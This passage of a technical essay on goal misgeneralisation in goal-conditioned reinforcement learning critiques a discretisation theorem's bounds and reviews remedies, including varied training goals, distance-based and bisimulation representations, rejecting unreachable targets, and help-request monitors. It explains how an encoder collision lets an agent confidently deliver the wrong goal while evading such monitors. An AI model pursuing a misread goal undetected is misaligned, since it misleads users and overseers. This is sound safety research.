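The discrete bound applies to J(q(g)), the return when q(g) replaces g everywhere, including in the reward. Suppose q maps the green apple to the pear's codes, and the agent delivers the pear in 95 of 100 trials. The return used in the theorem is then 0.95 for the green apple, even though the user, who wanted an apple, would count at most 5 successes.

J(q(g)) cannot be the return of an agent that sees the codes but earns rewards for the real goal. The last step of the proof relies on every goal in a group having the same return, which is false if the reward depends on whether the user wanted an apple or a pear.

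If the codebook has only one code, the encoder maps every request to "pear", and the agent brings a pear in 95% of trials whatever the user wants. The only group always has a 100% share, so ω doesn't apply. The theorem's average return over all goals is exactly 0.95. By this measure the agent generalises perfectly, even though it ignores the user's request.

The measure fits the version of DGRL in which the only reward is the fraction of matching codes. In that version, J(q(g)) describes the reward that the learning algorithm computes, and the theorem predicts how much of it the agent will get. In the mazes, however, the environment also gave a reward for reaching the goal.

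### Comparing the two bounds

Islam and colleagues say that discretisation improves the lower bound by ω. This is true only if the two agents do equally well in training, because each bound starts from that agent's own training return. In the example, ignoring the sampling term that both agents share, the continuous agent's bound is 0.945 − 0.13 = 0.815 and the discrete agent's is 0.885. But if snapping had removed details the arm needs, so that the discrete agent succeeded in only 75% of training trials, its bound would be 0.75, which is lower than 0.815 even without the penalty. A higher lower bound also doesn't show which agent does better, since either may do much better than its bound.

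The continuous bound is also less informative than it looks. Subtracting ω from the training average cancels the training returns and leaves

Σ_k (n_k/n) × (average J over all goals in group k).

To calculate this, a designer would need to know how well the agent does on all the goals in each group, including the unseen ones, which is what the theorem was supposed to bound.

Discretisation removes the penalty only by giving several goal pictures the same codes. If every picture has its own combination of codes, each group contains one picture, and its training and overall averages are equal. ω is then zero for the continuous agent too, so the two penalties are the same. This could well happen in a small maze where each position has one picture. When pictures do share codes, merging an apple with a pear counts as much of an improvement under the theorem as merging two pictures of a red apple.

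The proof doesn't establish that ω is positive. Islam and colleagues expect it to be, because training maximises the return only on the training goals. This is plausible, but the training goals can by chance have lower returns than average. If the training goals in one group are 12 steps away and the average goal in that group is 8 steps away, the maze returns are −7 and −3. That group's contribution to ω is then negative, which raises the continuous agent's bound.

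Under some technical conditions, ω provably tends to zero as the number of training goals grows. An agent that has practised with thousands of pictures of red apples will have seen most kinds of lighting, so there is little left for snapping to remove. Any advantage from this source is therefore largest when there are few training goals.

### How many training goals the bound needs

With few training goals, however, the sampling term is enormous. The theorem writes it with an unspecified constant c, but the proof shows that c is M√K. The full term is

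M√(2K ln(2/δ)/n).

Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, goals can receive 16 combinations of codes, and the designer wants 95% confidence, so δ = 0.05. With 8 training goals, the term is about 3.8. The theorem guarantees only that the average return is at least the training return minus 3.8, which is useless because returns can't be below 0. The term falls to 0.1 only with about 11,800 training goals.

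Part of this comes from a loose final step, where the proof replaces ln(2^K/δ) with the larger but simpler K ln(2/δ). Keeping the original expression roughly halves the term. It's possible to halve it again because the shares always add up to 1, so if some groups are too common in training, others must be too rare by the same total amount. With returns between 0 and 1, only the excess can make the training average too high.

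| Version of the sampling term, with 16 combinations | Value with 8 goals | Goals needed for 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Final form in the proof | 3.8 | 11,800 |
| Before the loose step | 1.9 | 2,800 |
| Halved again | 0.94 | 700 |

Even the tightest version guarantees a success rate of only 6% for an agent that trained perfectly on 8 goals. The guarantee weakens as the number of possible combinations grows. If goals could receive all 65,536 combinations of two codes in 16 segments, the final form would need about 48 million training goals to reach a bound of 0.1.

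The bound is almost uninformative when there are few training goals, which is when ω is likely to be largest. Once there are enough goals to make the bound useful, ω may already be small, though not necessarily, since a large network can memorise thousands of goals and still do badly on others. The theorem doesn't establish how fast ω shrinks as training goals are added.

### An explanation instead of a guarantee

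The best defence of the theorem is that it was meant to explain why discretisation helps, not to provide a numerical guarantee. The paper supports this reading, since it gives no value for c and introduces the result with the intuition that snapping removes variety among the goals in each group.

The theorem has some merit as an explanation. Snapping can stop the policy from responding to accidental details of a goal picture, which helps with the mildest kind of new goal, a new picture of an old goal.

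The explanation assumes that the encoder will give the new picture the right codes. If the encoder misreads the picture and gives it the pear's codes, the proof puts it in the pear's group, where it causes no loss. A continuous encoder that gave every picture of a red apple the same vector would have the same benefit as discretisation, because there would also be no variation within the group.

The reply addresses the complaint about the size of the sampling term, but the objection that the theorem measures success at the snapped goal remains unanswered, because an explanation of why agents reach the goals their users ask for has to be about those goals.

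### The earlier theorem for discrete communication

DGRL takes its segments and shared codebook from *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication* (Liu, Lamb and colleagues, 2021), which used them for messages between parts of a neural network. The two papers share several authors. The earlier paper also includes theorems that show more clearly what discretisation can and can't guarantee.

Let h be a message of m numbers, with G segments and L codes as in DGRL. Some function, such as a measure of the network's error, assigns each message a value between −α and α. The main theorem considers one combination of codes at a time and counts the value as 0 for messages that snap to any other combination. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average over n independent examples differs from the true average by at most

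α√((G ln L + ln(2/δ))/(2n)),

for every combination at once. Without discretisation, the theorem divides the space of messages into small balls instead of codes. G ln L becomes m ln(4√(nm)), and there is an extra term for how much the value can vary inside a ball.

Liu and colleagues give an example with 15 segments, 30 codes and messages of about 100,000 numbers. In this example, G ln L is 51, while its continuous counterpart is about a million if n is 1,000. With α = 1 and 95% confidence, the discrete bound is about 0.17 and the continuous one is at least 23. The error could never come near 23, so the continuous bound gives no information about how well continuous messages generalise.

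The discrete figure of 0.17 applies to each combination separately, which limits its use. A combination that occurs in 1% of messages contributes at most 0.01 to the average, so a bound of 0.17 on the error in its contribution is no help. Another theorem, in the paper's appendix, bounds the error of the whole network, but it has L^G, the number of combinations, in place of G ln L. In this example, L^G is about 1.4 × 10²². The DGRL theorem also depends on the number of combinations, but includes only those that goals can receive.

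The appendix theorem also covers a case that the DGRL proof leaves out, in which the network learns its encoder and codebook from the same examples. This adds a term to the bound that measures how many different encoders and codebooks the network could have learned. In a simplified version that ignores logarithms, the term adds 2Lm + 2ζ to the sum under the square root, where ζ is the number of parameters in the encoder. For an encoder with a million parameters, 2ζ alone would require about 200 million examples to bring the bound down to 0.1.

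In the appendix theorem, each example has an input x and a label y. The network receives only a discretised version of x, called its code, but its error is measured against the true y. The proof groups examples by both code and label. If an apple and a pear are mapped to the same code, they still have different labels, so the network's mistake on one of them counts as an error.

In the DGRL theorem, the goal is both the policy's input and the standard for judging success, and snapping changes both. One line of the proof has a stray superscript y on a group symbol, which suggests that the proof was adapted from a version with labels.

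Liu and colleagues compare their bound for continuous messages with Xu and Mannor's earlier work on "algorithmic robustness". Xu and Mannor divide all possible pairs of input and label into cells, and bound the error by one term for the number of cells and another for how much the error varies within a cell. The DGRL theorem has the same two parts, with ω measuring the variation within a cell, but it leaves out the labels.

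### What a theorem about the commanded goal would need

To put the label back, let S(g) be the agent's success at the commanded goal g when the policy receives q(g), with success between 0 and 1. For any goal that keeps its meaning after snapping, S(g) equals J(q(g)). For any other goal, S(g) could be as low as 0. So

E[S(g)] ≥ E[J(q(g))] − η,

where η is the probability that a goal's codes stand for a different goal. If the encoder and codebook misread 5% of requests, the user's success rate could be up to 5 points below the one in the theorem. For the agent with a single code, η is the share of requests for anything other than a pear.

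A theorem about commanded goals therefore has to make an assumption about η that holds for the new goals as well as the training goals. For the green apple, it would have to assume that the encoder records the kind of fruit, even though colour alone was enough in training, and that the policy can act on "apple, green". Discretisation doesn't make either assumption true. A designer could try to support them with more varied training goals or a suitable training objective, but justifying them would take more work than proving the theorem.

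If the new goals come from the same distribution as the training goals, the designer can bound the agent's success rate without assuming anything about the encoder. The designer can draw some goals that were not used in training, give them to the finished agent, and have a person check what it delivers. A pear counts as a failure if the user asked for an apple. By Hoeffding's inequality, 150 such goals are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate is no more than 10 percentage points below the observed one. This works for both continuous and discrete agents.

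## Other remedies: more varied goals, better representations and refusal

Discrete codes are meant to make an agent fail less often on new goals by changing the encoder's output. Designers can also train the agent on more varied goals, give the encoder a different training objective, or have the agent refuse some goals before acting on them.

### Training on more varied goals

The simplest way to stop an agent from relying on a coincidence is to break the coincidence in training. In CoinRun, agents ignored the coin because it had always been at the right end of the level. Langosco and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agents ran past the coin in the test, and higher percentages reduced it further.

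It is a little surprising that 2% is enough. The coin is worth 10 points, so an agent that always runs to the end loses at most 0.2 points per level on average by missing the misplaced coins. But an agent that goes for the coin loses no points in the other levels, so even this small difference favours going for the coin.

Maze agents needed much more variety. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner, and varied the size of the region from 1 to 16. As the region grew, the agents got better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but they still relied on location until the region was quite large. This is probably because the cheese in training was always near the corner, so going to the upper right and then looking for the cheese would have worked every time. In CoinRun, running to the end failed in some of the levels.

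Both games already gave the agents plenty of variety by generating a new layout for each level, but not the kind they needed to learn the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues leave open which kinds of variety help most.

*Dueling World Models* (2026) reports a case in which more varied data corrected an encoder's misreading of a goal. An agent in a grid of four rooms learned to predict the results of its actions, then planned by searching for a sequence of actions that would end at the goal. Episodes stopped as soon as the agent touched the goal, so none of the 200,000 recorded steps started there. The encoder placed the goal state 10.5 cells from its true position, compared with an error of about 0.005 cells for every other state. No plan appeared to end at the goal, and the success rate was 0%. When the experimenters let the agent walk through the goal while collecting data, the success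 rate rose to 100% in every run.

Before this change, the usual measures of prediction accuracy had looked perfect because they covered only states in the training data. The experimenters had not meant to leave the goal out, which illustrates the main objection to varied training: designers can't break a correlation, or fill a gap, that they haven't noticed. They might add green apples and still not realise that the tray was always blue when the user wanted a pear.

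*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a theoretical paper, generalises the objection. It defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if they lead to the same behaviour there but different behaviour elsewhere, and it shows that training in such an environment may result in goal misgeneralisation. It doesn't establish how often this will happen. But adding variety removes only the ambiguities that the added cases expose, and the agent's training score doesn't show which ones remain.

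Varying all the attributes at once is a partial remedy. A simulator can choose the fruit, its colour, the tray and the lamp independently, which breaks all the correlations between them, including those nobody noticed. But it can't vary an attribute that its designers left out. The number of combinations is also a problem, especially with a real robot, because someone has to find the objects, and ten kinds of fruit in ten colours make 100 combinations before the tray and lamp are included.

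The timing of the variety may matter too. Brown and Young found that early goals have lasting effects, so a designer who adds green apples only at the end of training might have to undo a preference for colour that including them from the start would have prevented.

### Describing a goal by its distance from every state

Another remedy is to change what information training encourages the encoder to keep. The dual goal representation of Park and colleagues describes a goal by its temporal distance from every state. In a five-cell corridor where the agent moves one cell per step, the fourth cell would be represented as (3, 2, 1, 0, 1). For the fruit agent, the goal "holding the green apple" might be 15 steps from the arm's resting position, 4 steps from a gripper just above the apple, and 0 steps from a gripper that already holds it.

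Park and colleagues prove that this representation has both of the properties they ask for, sufficiency and noise invariance. It is sufficient because, away from the goal, the best action a in state s is the one that maximises

Σ p(s′|s,a) γ^d(s′,g),

where p(s′|s,a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The goal enters this formula only through the distances d(s′,g), and the representation contains all of them.

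The representation is noise-invariant because two pictures of the same hidden state are equally far from every other state, so they are represented identically. In theory, this solves the problem of a red apple under a yellow lamp.

No network can store a distance from every possible state, so the practical method approximates the list. One encoder, ψ, takes the state and another, φ, takes the goal. Training adjusts both until ψ(s)·φ(g) predicts the best value achievable from s when the goal is g. Park and colleagues use a reward of −1 per step, so a goal d steps away has a value of −(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ), or about −14 when d = 15 and γ = 0.99. The method learns these values from recorded behaviour, then passes φ(g) to a separate policy, which a designer can train with any standard algorithm.

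They tested it on 20 tasks from OGBench, 13 with exact states as inputs and seven with images. The table compares it with giving the policy the raw goal. Both methods use the same learning algorithm, GCIVL.

| Task | Raw goal | Dual representation |
|---|---|---|
| Arm moving one cube | 52% | 89% |
| Arm moving two cubes | 35% | 60% |
| Arm rearranging everyday objects | 46% | 72% |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 16% | 28% |
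| Four-legged robot dribbling a ball | 47% | 31% |
| Average of all 13 tasks with exact states | 34% | 41% |
| Four-legged robot, large maze, pictures | 26% | 40% |
| Smaller button puzzle, pictures | 22% | 0% |
| Larger button puzzle, pictures | 65% | 0% |
| Average of all 7 tasks with pictures | 38% | 30% |

Park and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. Their method had the best average on the tasks with exact states, ahead of the raw goal and four other learned representations. It also did at least as well as the others on five of the seven picture tasks. But it did worse on the two puzzles, probably because it encodes the goal picture separately, so its average over all the picture tasks is lower than the raw goal's. The gains may also depend on the policy, since Sakib and colleagues found no consistent gain from using exact distances instead of learned ones in mazes.

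These results are for the benchmark's ordinary test goals. Park and colleagues also tested unfamiliar goals by adding random noise to the test goals in three environments, and the dual representation performed better than the raw goal. This supports noise invariance, but a noisy goal is a distorted version of a familiar one, so the experiment doesn't test new combinations or new objects.

The training objective could still help with the green apple if the recordings include a few moments when the gripper happened to be holding one, even though no user had asked for it. Getting from "holding the pear" to "holding the green apple" takes many steps, so an encoder that merged the two would predict some values badly, and training would push it to record the kind of fruit as well as the colour. This effect might be weak if the two fruits lie side by side, because they are then almost equally far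 from most positions of the arm, and the prediction errors occur mainly in the few states where the gripper is holding or touching one of them.

If green apples never appear in the recordings, the encoder has no distances to learn from. The theorems assume exact distances, so they offer no guarantee in this case.

### Grouping situations by the actions they require

Distances in one maze can be misleading in another, because moving a wall changes them. Abbasfar, Azimmohseni and Rohban address this in *Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation* (2026). Bisimulation is a way of grouping situations that are equivalent for the purpose of acting. Their version applies to pairs of a state and a goal, and trains an encoder ψ so that

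‖ψ(s₁,g₁) − ψ(s₂,g₂)‖ ≈ ‖a₁ − a₂‖ + γ‖ψ(s₁′,g₁) − ψ(s₂′,g₂)‖.

Here a₁ and a₂ are the recorded actions, and s₁′ and s₂′ are the states that follow. Two pairs have the same representation if they require the same actions all the way to the goal. If only the third action differs, by 1 unit, and γ is 0.9, the representations are 0.81 apart.

Abbasfar and colleagues use these representations to train reusable skills, such as walking in a particular direction. They also group states in which the same action has the same effect, and give the skills this grouping instead of the full state. The skills are meant to ignore irrelevant parts of the scene as a result. For example, a robot that had moved a kettle only with the microwave door closed should still be able to move it with the door open.

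They trained the skills in one maze layout and tested them in others. In the first test, a higher-level controller practised the new task and learned when to use each skill. The average success rate over ten settings was 83%, compared with 52% for HILP, a similar method that spreads its skills according to temporal distance.

In the second test, the agents received no further training but were given a sample of states from the new layout for planning a route. When the four-legged robot had learned from the two better sorts of recording, the new method succeeded in 55% to 76% of attempts, depending on the setting, and none of the five other methods exceeded 29%. In mazes with a simple moving point, the new method succeeded in only 34% to 53% of attempts, while one standard method reached between 72% and nearly 100%.

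The first test used new layouts, but the controller had already practised reaching the goal. A smaller comparison, using the large maze and the four-legged robot, tested new layouts and new tasks separately. In new layouts, the method scored 84% and HILP scored 45%. On new tasks, the method scored 66% and HILP scored 72%, a difference well within the margin of error. The method therefore helps an agent act in unfamiliar surroundings, but these results don't show that it helps with unfamiliar goals.

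For the fruit agent, this grouping would treat "red apple on the left" in one scene and "pear on the left" in another as the same, since both need the same movement. That is harmless when the encoder reads the scene and the goal correctly. But the encoder has to determine which movement a green apple calls for before it can group it with anything, and training has provided no examples of that.

### Separating attributes, and giving goals in words

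Qian and colleagues trained their cup-pushing robot's encoder to separate shape, colour and position by swapping parts of its vectors. They used cups in four shapes, four colours and 16 positions for training, then tested the robot on familiar cups and on cups with new shapes and colours.

The robot succeeded in 85.3% of trials with familiar cups and 84.0% with new ones. With 150 trials each, the difference is two successes. A policy given the true coordinates of the cup and the goal succeeded in 89.3%. With the earlier encoder of Nair and colleagues, which doesn't separate attributes, the robot succeeded in 16.0% of trials with familiar cups and 5.3% with new ones. On a real robot arm, the new method succeeded in 73.3% of trials with familiar cups and 70.0% with new ones.

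Removing the stage that swaps an attribute the two pictures share cut success with familiar cups from 85.3% to 21.3%. The separate position code also helped with practice. The training cups stood in roughly the central quarter of the image, but the system could generate practice goals anywhere in it by choosing new position codes.

This is good evidence that the robot could ignore a cup's appearance, but not that it could follow a request for a new combination. Its policy received the goal as only two numbers, which gave the position but not the shape or colour. A fruit agent built this way could put any fruit in the right place but couldn't choose between an apple and a pear.

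Separating attributes also requires some labels. These don't have to identify a cup as red, but they do have to show which pairs of pictures share a colour, shape or position. Someone has to decide in advance which attributes matter, so ripeness won't get its own part of the vector if nobody thought to include it. Qian and colleagues add that scenes with several objects remain an unsolved problem, and the fruit agent's tray is such a scene.

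Goals given in words already have some of this separation. "Green apple" has one word for the colour and another for the fruit, while a picture mixes the two in the same pixels. Words also make clear some details that a picture leaves ambiguous, such as whether the plate is part of the goal. An encoder pretrained on a large amount of text may have learned something about blue plums even if the robot's own data contain none. Neither a codebook nor a list of labelled attributes can provide that information.

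That knowledge is useful only if it affects the robot's actions. In the tests by Fei and colleagues, robot arms told to fetch butter mostly kept fetching soup, although the instructions were clear. The encoder also may not give separate words separate vectors. To find the plum on the tray, the robot still has to connect the word to what its camera shows. Language makes a new combination easier to express, and a pre-trained encoder may read it correctly, but the policy needs varied training to act on it.

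### Rejecting goals that seem impossible

Even the best encoder will sometimes misread a goal, and the agent could limit the damage by declining to act. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) develops a way for agents to reject targets they can't reach. Zhao's thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, presents the experiments in detail.

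Many planning agents set their own targets, using a network to imagine states that might be useful steps towards a goal. Some of these states are impossible to reach. Zhao and colleagues study this problem in a game where the agent must collect a sword and a shield, in either order, before it fights a monster, and can't drop either item. The agent can never reach a target in which it is missing from the picture. From the start of the game, it can reach a target in which it has only the shield, but it can't once it has picked up the sword.

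To detect such targets, they train an extra network to estimate D(s,g), the number of steps the agent will need to get from state s to target g. After each recorded step from s to s′, the estimate is updated to

D(s,g) ← 1 + D(s′,g),

where D(s′,g) is 0 if s′ satisfies the target, and infinite if the episode ends there without satisfying it. If nothing ever satisfies the target, each update adds another step and the estimate keeps growing.

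The network outputs probabilities for different numbers of steps to the target. The last category covers 16 steps or more, including "never". If the network gives a probability of 0.6 to arriving within 10 steps, 0.3 to taking between 11 and 15, and 0.1 to the last category, the agent has an estimated 90% chance of reaching the target within 15 steps. When nearly all the probability is in the last category, the agent can reject the target and imagine another.

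Choosing the training data is the difficult part. Hindsight relabelling uses only targets that the agent reached, so a network trained on them gets little practice at recognising impossible ones. Zhao and colleagues add targets that the agent's network generates and states from other episodes of the same task. For instance, they might pair a moment when the agent has only the sword with a target from another episode in which it had only the shield. In the mixture they mainly used, half the targets came from the same episode, a quarter came from other episodes and a quarter were generated by the agent's network.

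About 3% of the imagined targets in the game were permanently impossible, and about 5% were out of reach at that moment. These low rates matter more to an agent that plans several steps ahead. If 8% of targets are unreachable and each plan has five independently chosen targets, 34% of plans include at least one unreachable target.

They added the network to two planning agents, Skipper and LEAP, trained each on 50 versions of the game, and tested them on new versions, some with more obstacles and some with fewer. Over 20 training runs, both agents chose impossible targets less often and succeeded more often in these tests. The same was true in a second game, where LEAP improved much more than it had in the first. The best mixture of training data varied. For example, LEAP did best in the first game with extra imagined targets but none from other episodes.

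### Whether refusal can catch a misread goal

The method transfers well to some user-given goals. If the red apple is behind glass, the extra network could learn that the arm never reaches it, and the agent could report this instead of pushing against the glass until time runs out.

The blue plum is a harder case, because the network estimates whether a goal is reachable, not whether it is familiar. If the tray holds a plum that the gripper could pick up, the correct estimate is that the goal is possible, so refusing it would in one sense be a mistake. Refusing might still be better if the policy would otherwise fetch a red apple. But nothing in training ensures that an unfamiliar vector will get a low estimate, and the network could just as well give the plum a high one.

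A collision entirely defeats both the method and the agent's own success test. If the network receives the goal through the same encoder as the policy, it gets the pear's vector when the goal is the green apple, so it rates the two as equally easy to fetch. A detector of unfamiliar goals that uses only the vector would also fail, because the pear's vector is familiar. Training can also fail, because the extra network learns from a success test. If that test accepts a pear as a green apple, the network learns that fetching a pear reaches the goal.

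Refusal therefore changes the mixture of failures. Suppose users make 100 requests for new goals. Without a filter, the agent would fulfil 60, act aimlessly on 25 because their vectors are strange, and bring the wrong fruit on 15 because of collisions. A filter that refuses all 25 strange goals, and 10 of the good ones by mistake, leaves 50 successes and 15 failures. The failure rate among accepted goals falls from 40% to 23%. But in every remaining failure, the agent competently delivers the wrong fruit, and a user who has seen it refuse difficult requests may be less inclined to check the ones it accepts.

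### Asking for help

An agent that is unsure could ask a person instead of refusing. *INSIGHT* (2025) describes a system that monitors a robot arm controlled by π0-FAST, a policy that follows written instructions, to identify when the robot should ask for help. The system is trained on measures of the policy's uncertainty, together with labels for steps or whole episodes in which the robot did badly. The robot's 17 tasks include lifting, wiping and stirring in a toy kitchen, and the tests include conditions unlike those in training.

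*Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (2025) trains a separate helper to decide when an agent needs assistance. In one example, an agent looking for a stuffed toy in a cluttered house kept searching the same room. The helper detected that the agent was stuck and requested two interventions, after which the agent completed the task.

Both systems look for signs of trouble, so they suit agents that wander or hesitate. An agent whose encoder has merged the green apple with the pear shows no such signs, because its policy is as confident as if the user had asked for the pear. A monitor could detect the mistake only by using information that the policy doesn't have, such as the original goal picture read by a different encoder.

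If the encoder learned by reconstruction, the designer already has a decoder that could reveal some collisions. The decoder redraws a goal from its vector, so if the green apple and the pear have the same vector, it must draw the same thing for both. The robot could show this drawing to its user before it moves. A user who had asked for a green apple and saw a pear would know something was wrong. This check takes a person's time for every request, and a blurred drawing might hide the difference. The check also can't detect a policy that receives the right vector but fetches the wrong fruit.
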